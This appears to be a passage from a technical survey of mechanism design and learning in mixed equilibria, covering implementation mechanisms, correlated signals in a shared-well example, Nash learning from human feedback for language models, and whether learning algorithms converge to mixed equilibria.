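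After a challenge, or if the second reports differ, the designer also has a small chance of using a lottery from a menu instead. The menu contains one lottery for each set of preferences a player might have, and players with those preferences like that lottery best of those on the menu. The designer uses the first reports to choose the lottery, so players strictly prefer to make an honest first report whenever it might matter. A penalty makes every lottery on the menu worse than any ordinary outcome, so nobody tries to trigger the menu just to get a lottery.

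Fines give players a reason to be truthful in their second reports. If these reports disagree about player 2's preferences, player 2 pays a fine larger than any outcome could be worth. Player 1 receives that money if player 1's second report matches player 2's first report, and otherwise pays a fine too. With more possible preferences, the same rules apply to each player's reports about every other player.

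Suppose the second state is true and both players name the first, hoping to get a instead of c. Player 2 gains by making an honest first report, because that turns some of the a into b. Player 1 then gains by naming the second state, which matches player 2's first report and earns player 1 the fine. To avoid paying it, player 2 must also name the second state. Now both name the true state and get c. A false challenge would give player 2 only d, which is no better than c, plus a small chance of something worse from the menu.

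Chen and colleagues rule out mixed equilibria with roughly this argument. Suppose that in some equilibrium the second reports sometimes differ, or somebody sometimes challenges. The menu is then used with some probability, so the first reports that matter must always be honest. If a player's first report is always honest, everyone else must describe that player honestly in their second report, since a false description costs more than it could gain. The player must then give the same description or pay. Everyone therefore always names the true state, so the second reports never differ and nobody has a reason to challenge, which contradicts the assumption.

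So in every equilibrium all players name the same state and nobody challenges. That state may still be false. But if its target differed from the true state's target, monotonicity guarantees that some player could ask for an outcome they actually prefer to the reported state's target, but would not prefer if the report were true. That player would challenge. Since nobody does, the two states must have the same target, so the false report still leads to the intended outcome.

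A simpler mechanism would ask every player to report the state and fine those whose reports disagree. Chen and colleagues show that with three or more players this works if players use only pure strategies, but it brings back unwanted mixed equilibria. The first report and the menu are therefore needed to remove those equilibria.

The mechanism requires players who value money in the same way whatever the outcome, and a designer who knows the finite list of utility functions they might have. Jackson's example has no money, so his proof that finite mechanisms fail still holds there. The basic version also requires heavy fines. With three or more players, the fines can be as small as the designer likes if the target is monotonic even without money. The designer asks for the state many times and lets each answer decide only a small share of the outcome, so a small fine outweighs the gain from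 any one lie. With two players, small fines also require an outcome that both always rank last or joint last, such as c in Jackson's example.

A longer version of the paper, Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2021), relaxes the requirement to know the players' utilities. It gives a condition under which one mechanism works for every utility function that fits the players' rankings, but that mechanism has infinitely many possible messages.

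Some economists instead exclude unwanted equilibria by assuming that players avoid them, for example because they involve weakly dominated messages. A designer can then implement almost any target, monotonic or not. However, Chen and colleagues cite work by Chung and Ely and by Aghion and others showing that the target must be monotonic if the result is to hold when players have slight doubts about the state. Chen and colleagues' own mechanism still works under such doubts because it takes every equilibrium into account.

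### Settling for almost always

A designer who accepts a small chance of the wrong outcome no longer needs the target to be monotonic. In virtual implementation, the target only has to occur with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1992 that finite mechanisms can virtually implement a very wide range of targets.

The election by Borda count shows why a small chance of error helps. When one member's ranking changes from P, R, S, Q to P, Q, R, S, the winner should change from P to Q, but any equilibrium that elects P survives. Suppose the designer instead aims for a lottery in which P wins 97% of the time and each of the others wins 1% of the time. The designer can then offer to move R's 1% chance to Q. The member would refuse under the first ranking, where Q is last, but accept under the second, where Q is ahead of R. The designer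 can therefore tell from the member's response that the state has changed, which the member's preference for P could not show because P is first in both rankings.

Abreu and Matsushima also avoided predicting which equilibrium players reach. They assumed that players discard any message that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then any message that becomes worse once those are gone, and so on. In their mechanism, the surviving messages all lead to nearly the intended outcome. As Chatterji and colleagues point out, every message that players use in a mixed equilibrium survives this elimination, so a mechanism that works for all surviving messages also works for all mixed equilibria.

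The designer must carry out the wrong outcome when the lottery picks it. In 1,000 elections with the 97% lottery, a candidate who should have lost would win about 30. Mezzetti and Renou object that this literature relies heavily on selecting undesirable outcomes in equilibrium. The designer can make such outcomes rarer, but honest reports then matter less to the players. If R's chance were only 0.001%, a member might not bother to think about the trade. Virtual implementation therefore suits frequent decisions with modest stakes better than a single irreversible decision.

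### Removing only the mixtures that players prefer

Chatterji and colleagues use neither money nor lotteries. They accept that some unwanted mixed equilibria will remain but try to make sure that no mixed equilibrium is "compelling", so that the players have no shared reason to choose one.

Suppose that in the second state of Jackson's example both players strictly prefer c to d. Let their payoffs be 2 for their favourite, 1 for their second choice, 0.5 for c and 0 for d. Each player names a whole number from 0 to K, and the rules are as follows:

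- If both name K, they get c.
- If both name the same number below K, they get a.
- If player 2's number is one higher than player 1's and below K, they get b. In this comparison, 0 counts as one higher than K − 1.
- Otherwise, they get d.

With K = 2, this is Jackson's mechanism under different labels. In the second state, the only pure equilibrium is still for both players to name K. In the unwanted mixed equilibrium, both players pick at random from the numbers below K, so a and b each occur with probability 1/K. Each player gets 2 from one of these outcomes and 1 from the other, so the expected payoff is 3/K. With K = 2 that is 1.5, much better than the 0.5 from c, but with K = 10 it is only 0.3. Chatterji and colleagues' proof covers all mixed equilibria, including those in which players sometimes name K, and shows that with these payoffs none of them is compelling once K is at least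 6.

The extra numbers also make the intended equilibrium easier to reach. If the other player names K with probability s and otherwise picks at random from the lower numbers, naming K earns 0.5s and naming a lower number earns 3(1 − s)/K. Naming K is therefore better only if s is above 75% when K = 2, but the threshold falls to 37.5% when K = 10.

The remedy can backfire if players end up in the mixed equilibrium anyway. With K = 10, they get d, the outcome they both like least, 80% of the time, whereas with K = 2 they would never get it. Neither player can do better by deviating alone, because the other never names K, and naming K alone gives d for certain. Raising K makes the mixed equilibrium worse for the players but doesn't remove it, so the designer relies on them to avoid it.

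The designer doesn't need to know the players' utilities exactly, only a lower limit on how much they care about the difference between any two outcomes. The general result covers two players and requires a suitable outcome for disagreements, such as d here. Both players must prefer the target to that outcome, unless the two are the same, in which case the mechanism must not include any outcome that both players prefer to it. Jackson's original example doesn't meet this condition because of the tie between c and d.

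### Limiting the damage from departures

A mechanism with only good equilibria can still produce a bad outcome if a player makes a mistake. In *Safe implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2025) therefore ask the designer for a second list of outcomes, those that are acceptable in each state. The outcome must still be on that list if up to a set number of players depart from an equilibrium.

This limits the threats a designer can use. For example, the lotteries on the menu in Chen and colleagues' mechanism never occur in equilibrium, but one player's mistake could trigger them, so the lotteries would have to be acceptable too.

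Suppose a designer targets a single outcome in each state and, in at least one state, accepts only that outcome even after a player deviates. The target must then be the same in every state, because no player can change the outcome alone in that state's equilibrium, which makes the same messages an equilibrium in every other state. For designers who accept more outcomes after a deviation, Gavan and Penta find conditions that generalise Maskin's and can be quite permissive in economic applications. But safe implementation is impossible when the players may have a very wide range of preferences.

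Chopra, Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, add a safety requirement to Mezzetti and Renou's approach and find that it removes much of what the approach gained. Suppose the designer wants any efficient outcome, but in one state considers some outcome y unacceptable even as the result of a mistake. In a second state, everybody ranks y first and the other outcomes as before. A player who deviates from an equilibrium in the first state can reach only acceptable outcomes, and nobody's ranking of those has changed. The same equilibria therefore exist in the second state and lead to the same outcomes, although only y is now efficient. So if all such states are possible, a designer with this target cannot impose any safety restriction.

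Chopra and colleagues also describe a rule that is compatible with safety. Suppose five committee members choose one of seven budget levels. Each has a different favourite and, on either side of it, prefers levels closer to it. The designer accepts the median member's favourite or, as a concession to the others, either neighbouring level. A mechanism can implement this rule in mixed equilibria and, if up to two members depart from equilibrium, still keep the budget between the lowest and highest favourites that any member could have, given the median.

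How much this guarantee protects depends on which favourites the designer can rule out beforehand. If favourites can lie anywhere, the range covers all seven levels and the guarantee excludes none of them. If the designer knows that nobody's favourite is the highest level, the guarantee excludes that level.

### Adding a signal instead of new rules

Sometimes a designer can't change the rules but can talk to the players. In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, in which players choose their actions after receiving a shared signal, and no player gains by disobeying it. The signal may give each player different information.

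The two farms sharing the well are playing a game of Chicken. Each gets 6 if both are moderate and 0 if both are heavy. If only one is heavy, it gets 7 and its neighbour gets 2. Suppose the water authority shuffles three cards, marked "both moderate", "only the first farm heavy" and "only the second farm heavy". It draws one and privately tells each farm only its own instruction.

A farm told to draw heavily knows that its neighbour was told to draw moderately, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A farm told to draw moderately knows only that its neighbour is equally likely to draw moderately or heavily, so obeying earns ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 and disobeying earns ½ × 7 = 3.5. Neither farm gains by disobeying. The well never runs dry, and each farm earns an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium.

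The authority can do slightly better by changing the odds. Let x be the probability of "both moderate", and split the rest equally between the other two cards. A farm with the instruction to be moderate obeys as long as

6x + 2(1 − x)/2 ≥ 7x,

which gives x ≤ 1/2. At x = 1/2, each farm earns 5.25 on average, the most that any signal can achieve for both. The table compares this with other patterns of play.

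| Pattern of play | Both moderate | One heavy | Both heavy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Public coin toss for who draws heavily | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Private instructions, three equal cards | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Best private instructions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Worst instructions that farms would obey | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3.6 |

A public coin toss to decide which farm draws heavily also keeps the well from running dry, but it gives the farms slightly less than the mixed equilibrium does because they are never both moderate. Private instructions do better because a farm told to be moderate doesn't know whether the other was told the same. If it knew that both were, it would draw heavily and earn 7 instead of 6.

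The farms therefore have to trust the authority to keep the instructions secret and to draw the cards with the odds it announced. Each farm has a reason to bribe the authority, because a farm that always received the heavy instruction would earn 7 a season instead of 5 if its neighbour kept obeying. The neighbour could detect this only from a long record of its own instructions.

Even an honest authority can do harm by choosing bad odds, and players may still follow its signal. Suppose both farms receive the heavy instruction one time in five, and otherwise exactly one of them does. A farm with the heavy instruction then faces a moderate neighbour with probability 2/3. It expects 4⅔ from either action, so it has no reason to disobey. But the well runs dry more often than in the mixed equilibrium, and the farms earn only 3.6 on average.

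In small games, standard linear programming easily finds the best signal because the conditions for obedience are linear in the probabilities. This avoids the difficulties of finding Nash equilibria. But a signal adds an equilibrium without removing the old ones. If each farm expects the other to ignore the authority and draw moderately with probability 2/3, ignoring the authority is a best reply, and the well still runs dry one time in nine. The signal therefore does not achieve full implementation.

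A signal also can't produce every outcome the designer wants. At the well, the farms are both moderate at most half the time in any correlated equilibrium. In the inspection game, a signal changes nothing, because whenever an instruction gives one side useful information about what the other will do, somebody gains by disobeying. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore the original mixed one. With the numbers from Rauhut and Junker's experiment, theory still predicts that half the players will break the rule, whatever the authority tells either side.

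## Training language models on preferences as a symmetric game

The designers discussed so far set rules for players with their own aims. Some researchers who train language models instead choose the payoffs and train a model to play the equilibrium strategy, which is the finished product. That strategy can still differ from what they wanted, because the payoffs determine how often the model gives each response.

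Developers commonly tune a model on comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, they use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer y to z is

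exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))).

Scores can't represent a cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the scores with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the share of raters who prefer the first. Two copies of the language model each propose a response, and each copy's payoff is the share of raters who prefer its response, minus one half. If 70% of raters prefer one copy's response, that copy earns 0.2 and the other earns −0.2.

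This game is symmetric and zero-sum. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible responses. No other policy wins, on average, more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and others had already studied this objective, and its solution is also known as a von Neumann winner.

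The main algorithm of Munos and colleagues trains the model against a blend of its current and starting versions, rather than an exact copy, and penalises it for moving far from the starting version. In a test on summarising text, a larger language model preferred the best variant's summaries to those of an RLHF model about 60% of the time. Training against an exact copy did no better than RLHF. Munos and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of the methods, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

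Much of the later work concerns the training procedure, because the players' strategies can cycle around an equilibrium without converging to it. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a stabilising step and applies it to language models. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies training that keeps collecting new comparisons, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to image generators.

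### A cycle of three responses

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A. The payoffs to the copy that chooses the row are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, so each response's probability is proportional to the stake between the other two. The probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 0.1 : 0.4 : 0.2, which makes them 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. Each response earns 0 against this mixture. For example, A earns 4/7 × 0.2 − 2/7 × 0.4 = 0.

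B is the most common response because only B beats C, and C beats A easily. Improving a response can make it rarer, just as doubling rock's prize made rock rarer. If 80% of raters, instead of 70%, preferred A to B, A's probability would fall from 1/7 to 1/8.

These percentages are impossible if every rater has a consistent ranking. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the percentages can add up to at most 200%, but these add up to 220%. Percentages of 60%, 55% and 70% are possible, and they halve every payoff, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. They arise, for example, if 30% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 25% rank them B, C, A, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 15% rank them C, B, A.

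| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who rank it first | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Equilibrium policy | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| RLHF, fully optimised | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, so RLHF selects C, which has the highest Borda count. The equilibrium policy gives all three responses, but it gives B most often, even though the fewest raters rank B first.

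Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can suit diverse raters better than RLHF does. This advantage depends on the raters' combined preferences forming a cycle, as they do in the paper's example of three groups of nearly equal size. There, a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches RLHF from always giving one response to always giving another, whereas the equilibrium still gives each of the three responses about a third of the time.

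### A majority of 51%

Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to every other response. A earns 0.01 against each of the others and 0 against itself, so the only equilibrium is always to answer A. With two responses, A and B, the policy switches entirely to B if support for A falls from 51% to 49%. A designer who wanted the model's responses to match the split in raters' preferences would get A 100% of the time instead of 51%.

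When a question has a right answer, this may be what the designer wants. If 80% of raters recognise it, a model that gave answers in the same proportions as the raters would be wrong one time in five. On a matter of opinion, the equilibrium removes the view of almost half the raters.

Drawing more responses from the equilibrium policy doesn't recover the view expressed in B. Ten draws would all be A, while ten draws from an even mixture of A and B would include both 99.8% of the time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proposes a different symmetric game for models that offer several responses and let the user choose. With k draws from that game's symmetric equilibrium, the user's choice wins at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons with any policy that offers a single response.

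### When the equilibrium is mixed

A Condorcet winning response is one that a majority prefers to each of the others. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) strengthen Duersch and colleagues' result on pure equilibria in symmetric zero-sum games. If no two responses tie, the preference game has a pure equilibrium exactly when there is a Condorcet winning response. Always giving that response is then the only equilibrium.

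They also prove that some set of scores agrees with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle, a cycle of majority preferences like the one above. A cycle doesn't guarantee mixing, because a majority may prefer a fourth response to each response in the cycle.

To estimate how often mixing occurs, Liu and colleagues assume that each rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses n grows. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero at a rate that depends on the number of raters. With three raters, it falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about a tenth as likely. They conclude that training towards the equilibrium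 is more likely than RLHF to keep a model's responses varied.

This conclusion depends on a fixed panel of raters judging ever more responses. In the same model, the chance that a rater puts y above z is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If the weights differ and the list of responses is fixed, the majority of a large enough panel will almost certainly prefer the response with the larger weight in every pair, so the response with the largest weight will win. The cycles here come from small panels, not from the wider population's opinions. Real populations may have cycles too, but the theorem doesn't show how often.

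A mixed equilibrium uses only responses in the Smith set, the smallest group in which each response beats every response outside the group. Suppose 51% of raters prefer each of A, B and C to a fourth response, D. The equilibrium never includes D, although 49% of raters prefer it to each of the others. If a policy included D, the opponent could win on average by playing the same policy without D. The equilibrium may also leave out a response that is in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a cycle, where the equilibrium plays three of them a third of the time each and never uses the fourth.

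### Could another payoff mirror opinion?

In a follow-up, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask what happens if the payoff is some other function Ψ(t) of the share t who prefer a response. They call a game Smith consistent if its equilibrium policies use only responses in the Smith set. Assuming no ties and a function that is continuous at t = 1/2, this holds exactly when

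Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

The first condition makes the game equivalent to a symmetric zero-sum game, and the second makes a minority response lose. The functions t − 1/2 and log(t/(1 − t)), the log-odds, satisfy both conditions.

Designers can thus choose among many payoffs without giving any probability to responses outside the Smith set, but their choice still affects the probabilities within it. In the 70/60/90 cycle, log-odds payoffs raise B's probability from 57% to 64%. If the payoff depends only on which response the majority prefers, each response has a probability of one third.

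A faulty preference model can violate the first condition. For example, a model that favours whichever response comes first may estimate that 55% prefer y to z and also that 55% prefer z to y. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use allow this, so training on them may produce responses from outside the Smith set.

Preference matching is a stricter goal that requires the equilibrium policy to equal a target reflecting the full spread of opinion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the target gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two responses and a 51/49 split in preferences, the target probabilities are 51% and 49%.

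This goal conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winning response, because under Bradley–Terry the response with the highest score is one. Shi and colleagues prove that dropping that requirement doesn't make the goal achievable. They let the two players have different payoffs. If the first player chooses response i and the second chooses j, the first player's payoff is a constant C when i = j and f(p_i/p_j) otherwise, where p_i is the target probability of response i and f is a smooth function. The payoff depends on a ratio because comparing two responses gives only the ratio of their target probabilities. Neither C nor f may depend on the target or on the number of responses, n. For any such C and f, there is some target that is not the first player's only equilibrium policy.

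The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. If the target uses every response and is the only solution, it must make the opponent indifferent between all responses.
2. This must remain true when a little of the target's probability moves from one response to another. With five or more responses, that forces f(x) to have the form a/x + b.
3. With this f, the first player's expected payoff when the opponent gives response j is b + (C + (n − 1)a − b)p_j. For this to be the same for every j, b must equal C + (n − 1)a.
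4. Since a, b and C can't depend on n, a must be zero and b must equal C. Every payoff is then the same, so every policy is an equilibrium and the target isn't the only one.

Matching becomes possible if the payoff can depend on n, the number of possible responses to a prompt. One solution gives the first player a payoff of n − 1 when the responses are the same and −p_j/p_i when they differ. With two responses, this is a lopsided version of Matching Pennies, and playing 51/49 leaves the opponent indifferent. But a designer can't use this payoff in practice because n is enormous and unknown.

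The theorem leaves open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work. It also doesn't cover the penalty that developers usually add for moving away from a reference model, such as the starting version. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. If τ is the weight of the penalty and a share s of raters prefers A to B, the equilibrium odds of A in a two-response game are

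reference odds × exp((s − 1/2)/τ).

If the reference model gives each response half the time and 51% of raters prefer A, then A's probability is 73% for τ = 0.01 and 51% for τ = 0.25. So the penalty can prevent collapse, and in this case τ = 0.25 matches the raters. However, when 90% of raters prefer A, τ = 0.25 gives A a probability of only 83%. If the reference model answers A 80% of the time and raters split 51/49, A's probability at τ = 0.25 is 81%, so much of the variety comes from the reference model rather than the raters' opinions. Shi and colleagues point out that Xiao and others achieved preference matching in RLHF by changing the penalty, which suggests that a suitable penalty might also work in the game.

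### The case for the equilibrium as a voting rule

A designer may reasonably want the model to follow majorities, and voting theory offers a strong argument for using the equilibrium to do so. Peter Fishburn studied the same solution in 1984 as a way to choose among candidates by lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines a maximal lottery as one whose expected majority margin against any other lottery is never negative. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy for a single prompt is a maximal lottery.

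Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two conditions, neither of which involves games. The first is that if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, the combined electorate should choose it too. The second is, roughly, that replacing one option with several similar versions should not change the other options' chances. No rule that avoids lotteries meets both. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a later result that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system that satisfies Arrow's axioms, a set of requirements that no reasonable non-random rule can meet. In the paper's experiment, a language model trained on cyclic preferences over three colours gives each colour about a third of the time.

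An example from Liu and colleagues shows how scores can contradict a majority preference. Two raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, and three rank them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers Z to each of the others, so the equilibrium is always to answer Z. But if first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, X beats Z by 12 to 11, and a model fully optimised with RLHF always answers X. Without Y, Z would have the higher score, so the choice between X and Z depends on whether Y is included, even though all five raters rank Y below X.

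These arguments support using the equilibrium to make a collective decision, but they don't make it representative. In this example, the two raters who prefer X still never get it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that adding a near-copy of a response can change the lottery, however close the copy is. If response A beats every other response and 50.1% of raters prefer a reworded A to the original, all the weight moves to the new wording. This is harmless if both versions mean the same thing, but it makes training sensitive to noise. *S-SPPO* (2026) finds that training a model against itself can degrade its policy when the preference model assigns a confident win to one of two responses with the same meaning. As a remedy, it neutralises the training signal from such pairs.

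## Whether learning algorithms reach mixed equilibria

At an equilibrium, no player has a reason to change strategy, but players who start elsewhere may never reach it. Most real players don't calculate equilibria. For example, farmers copy a neighbour who did well, and software adjusts its behaviour after each reward. Whether such players end up mixing depends on the kind of game and on whether they adapt as one group or as separate individuals.

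### A population that copies success

Suppose a large population plays a symmetric two-action game in random pairs, and each player always uses the same action. Let x be the share who use A. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary biology, the number of players using an action grows faster the higher its average payoff, because successful players have more offspring or more imitators. As Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, shows, x then changes at the rate

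dx/dt = x(1 − x)(average payoff of A − average payoff of B).

With the payoffs a, b, c and d of the general two-action table, this becomes

dx/dt = (a − c + d − b) x(1 − x)(x − p*),

where p* is the equilibrium probability of A. In an anti-coordination game the first factor is negative, so x falls when it is above p* and rises when it is below. At the well the equation is dx/dt = −3x(1 − x)(x − 2/3), and any population with both kinds of farm moves towards two-thirds moderate. Osborne and Rubinstein wanted an account of the forces that hold population shares at their equilibrium values, and for anti-coordination games this is one.

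In a coordination game the first factor is positive, and x moves away from p*. For the original stag hunt, dx/dt = 4x(1 − x)(x − 3/4), so x = 3/4 separates the two basins of attraction.

The biologist John Maynard Smith expressed the same contrast without an equation of motion. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, any small group of mutants with another strategy dies out. Mutants must not do better than the incumbents against incumbents. If they do equally well, the incumbents must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. For a mixed equilibrium everything depends on the second condition, because any other mixture of the same actions earns just as much against it. At the well, suppose mutants are moderate with probability q. Against a mutant, an incumbent earns

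(2/3 − q)(2 − 3q) = 3(2/3 − q)²

more than another mutant would. This is positive unless q is 2/3, so the mixture is evolutionarily stable. In the stag hunt the corresponding difference is −4(3/4 − q)², and the mutants spread.

*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) points out that the Hawk–Dove mixture is evolutionarily stable but not a strict equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium each player has only one best reply, so every strict equilibrium is pure.

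Old information can destroy the stability of a mixture. Miękisz describes a result by Tao and Wang for anti-coordination games in which players imitate according to payoffs from τ units of time ago. The mixture remains stable only if

τ < π(c − a + b − d) / (2(c − a)(b − d)).

This limit equals the time copying without a delay would take to correct about four-fifths of a small departure from equilibrium. With longer delays, players keep switching to an action after too many others already have, and the population oscillates. In a variant where the delay comes from reproduction instead of imitation, the mixture stays stable for any length of delay.

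With three actions, a population may cycle even without a delay. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, the product of the three actions' population shares never changes. That product is highest when each share is 1/3, so a population that starts anywhere else can't reach that point.

### When each player learns alone

In a single population, a farm's typical opponent changes exactly as the population does. Now suppose the same two farms share a well every season, and each adjusts its own probability of moderation, x for the first farm and y for the second. The equations become

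dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 3x).

If x and y start equal, they stay equal and both approach 2/3 as before. If they start even slightly apart, the difference grows. Close to the mixed equilibrium, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2/3 per unit of time, so it doubles roughly once per unit. The farm that starts slightly more moderate ends up always drawing moderately, while its neighbour ends up always drawing heavily.

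*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) finds the same pattern in a Hawk–Dove game between two players who learn separately. Learning draws the players toward one of the two asymmetric equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point, which attracts along one line and repels in other directions, so the players reach it only if they start out identical.

A water authority could therefore see different results under the same permits. If farms swap neighbours every season, the population settles at the mixed equilibrium and one well in nine runs dry. If neighbours stay together and learn from each other, the wells stop running dry, but one farm in each pair earns 7 and the other 2.

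### Learning without regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the payoff that the best single action would have earned against the opponents' actual play, minus what the player earned. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over rounds, shrinks to zero. A widely used family called follow the regularised leader keeps a running score of what each action would have earned, then chooses the mixture with the best total score after subtracting a penalty for extreme mixtures. With one common penalty, the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and in continuous time this gives the replicator dynamics.

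In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach equilibrium. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) restates this result, which goes back to Freund and Schapire in 1999. Suppose player 1 has earned G per round. Because player 1 has no regret, no fixed action would have earned player 1 more than G against player 2's average strategy. Player 2 has earned −G per round and also has no regret, so no fixed action by player 2 would have held player 1's average strategy below G. The two average strategies are therefore best replies to each other.

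The strategies themselves may never settle down. In Matching Pennies, let the players show heads with probabilities x and y. Under the replicator dynamics the product

x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

stays constant. It reaches its maximum of 1/16 only at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/2, so players who start elsewhere circle for ever. If they start at 90% and 50%, each probability swings between 90% and 10% while averaging 50%. An outsider who knew the current probabilities could at times win nine rounds in ten.

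A language model trained towards an equilibrium policy can cycle in the same way, so its latest version may be far from equilibrium even when the average of all its versions is close to it.

Outside zero-sum games, no-regret learning guarantees only that the long-run record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, patterns in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before receiving the signal. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), correlated equilibrium requires a stronger property, no swap regret, which means that, looking back, no player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The two properties are equivalent when each player has two actions. But the correlated equilibria of the well game include the harmful signal under which the well runs dry one time in five, so the absence of regret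 alone doesn't rule out a long-run record with that outcome.

Play can be unpredictable even when swap regret vanishes and average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six players and two actions each, in which play is chaotic. The chaos requires certain players to start exactly alike. In the paper's simulations, slight asymmetry led play into simpler cycles, and which cycle it reached depended on tiny differences in the starting point.

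The most general negative result is in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020). An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if strategies that start close to it stay close and converge to it. The paper's three theorems concern players who all use follow-the-regularised-leader in continuous time, learn separately, and know exactly what every action would earn at each moment.

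1. In any finite game, an equilibrium in which every player uses every action can't be asymptotically stable.
2. Only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable, which also excludes equilibria where only some players mix or where players mix over some of their actions. This theorem assumes that every unused action earns strictly less than the actions in use, as is true in almost all games.
3. If the penalty keeps every probability above zero, as in the replicator dynamics, any asymptotically stable set of strategies contains at least one combination of pure strategies. A cycle among mixed strategies can't attract everything near it unless it reaches a pure combination.

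The first theorem rests on the fact that the rate at which an action's score rises depends on the other players' strategies and not on the player's own scores. Any set of starting scores therefore keeps its volume as the scores evolve, although its shape may change. A fully mixed equilibrium cannot attract everything nearby, because the set would then have to shrink to a point.

This does not contradict the stable mixture in the population model. A single population has only one set of scores, and these do affect their own later changes, because each farm meets others that are changing in the same way. Flokas and colleagues' theorems are also consistent with the results on averages. Matching Pennies fits both, since its strategies circle near the equilibrium if they start near it but never converge.

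Their players observe expected payoffs, but real players usually see only the opponent's actions. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) proves a related result for learners who respond to the opponent's past actions. A designer can try other algorithms, but *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that because Nash equilibria are hard to compute, any algorithm is unlikely to reach one quickly in every game.

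### Teams that share one policy

A developer can also train a single policy and copy it to every agent, so they cannot learn different policies. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies this approach in teams whose members all receive the same payoff.

Suppose two identical robots each choose one of two tasks at the same moment, and the team succeeds only if both tasks get done. If a shared policy picks the first task with probability p, the team succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p). The best shared policy is to toss a coin, which succeeds half the time. If the developer assigns one task to each robot, the team always succeeds. (Emmons and colleagues tell the story with two driverless taxis and two groups of passengers.)

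Let the robots now have separate policies, p and q. The chance of success is

p + q − 2pq.

If q is 1/2, the chance of success is 1/2 whatever p is, so retraining only one robot doesn't change it. Moving both probabilities to 0.6 lowers success to 48%, but moving one to 0.6 and the other to 0.4 raises it to 52%, and moving them further apart can raise it to 100%. The coin toss therefore gives the highest success rate when both robots use the same probability, but the lowest among pairs of probabilities equally far above and below 1/2.

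Emmons and colleagues prove that the first half of this pattern holds in general. A shared policy is locally optimal if no small change to it, made by all team members together, raises the team's expected payoff. When everyone uses such a policy, the team is in a Nash equilibrium, so no member can raise the expected payoff by changing their own policy alone, however large the change.

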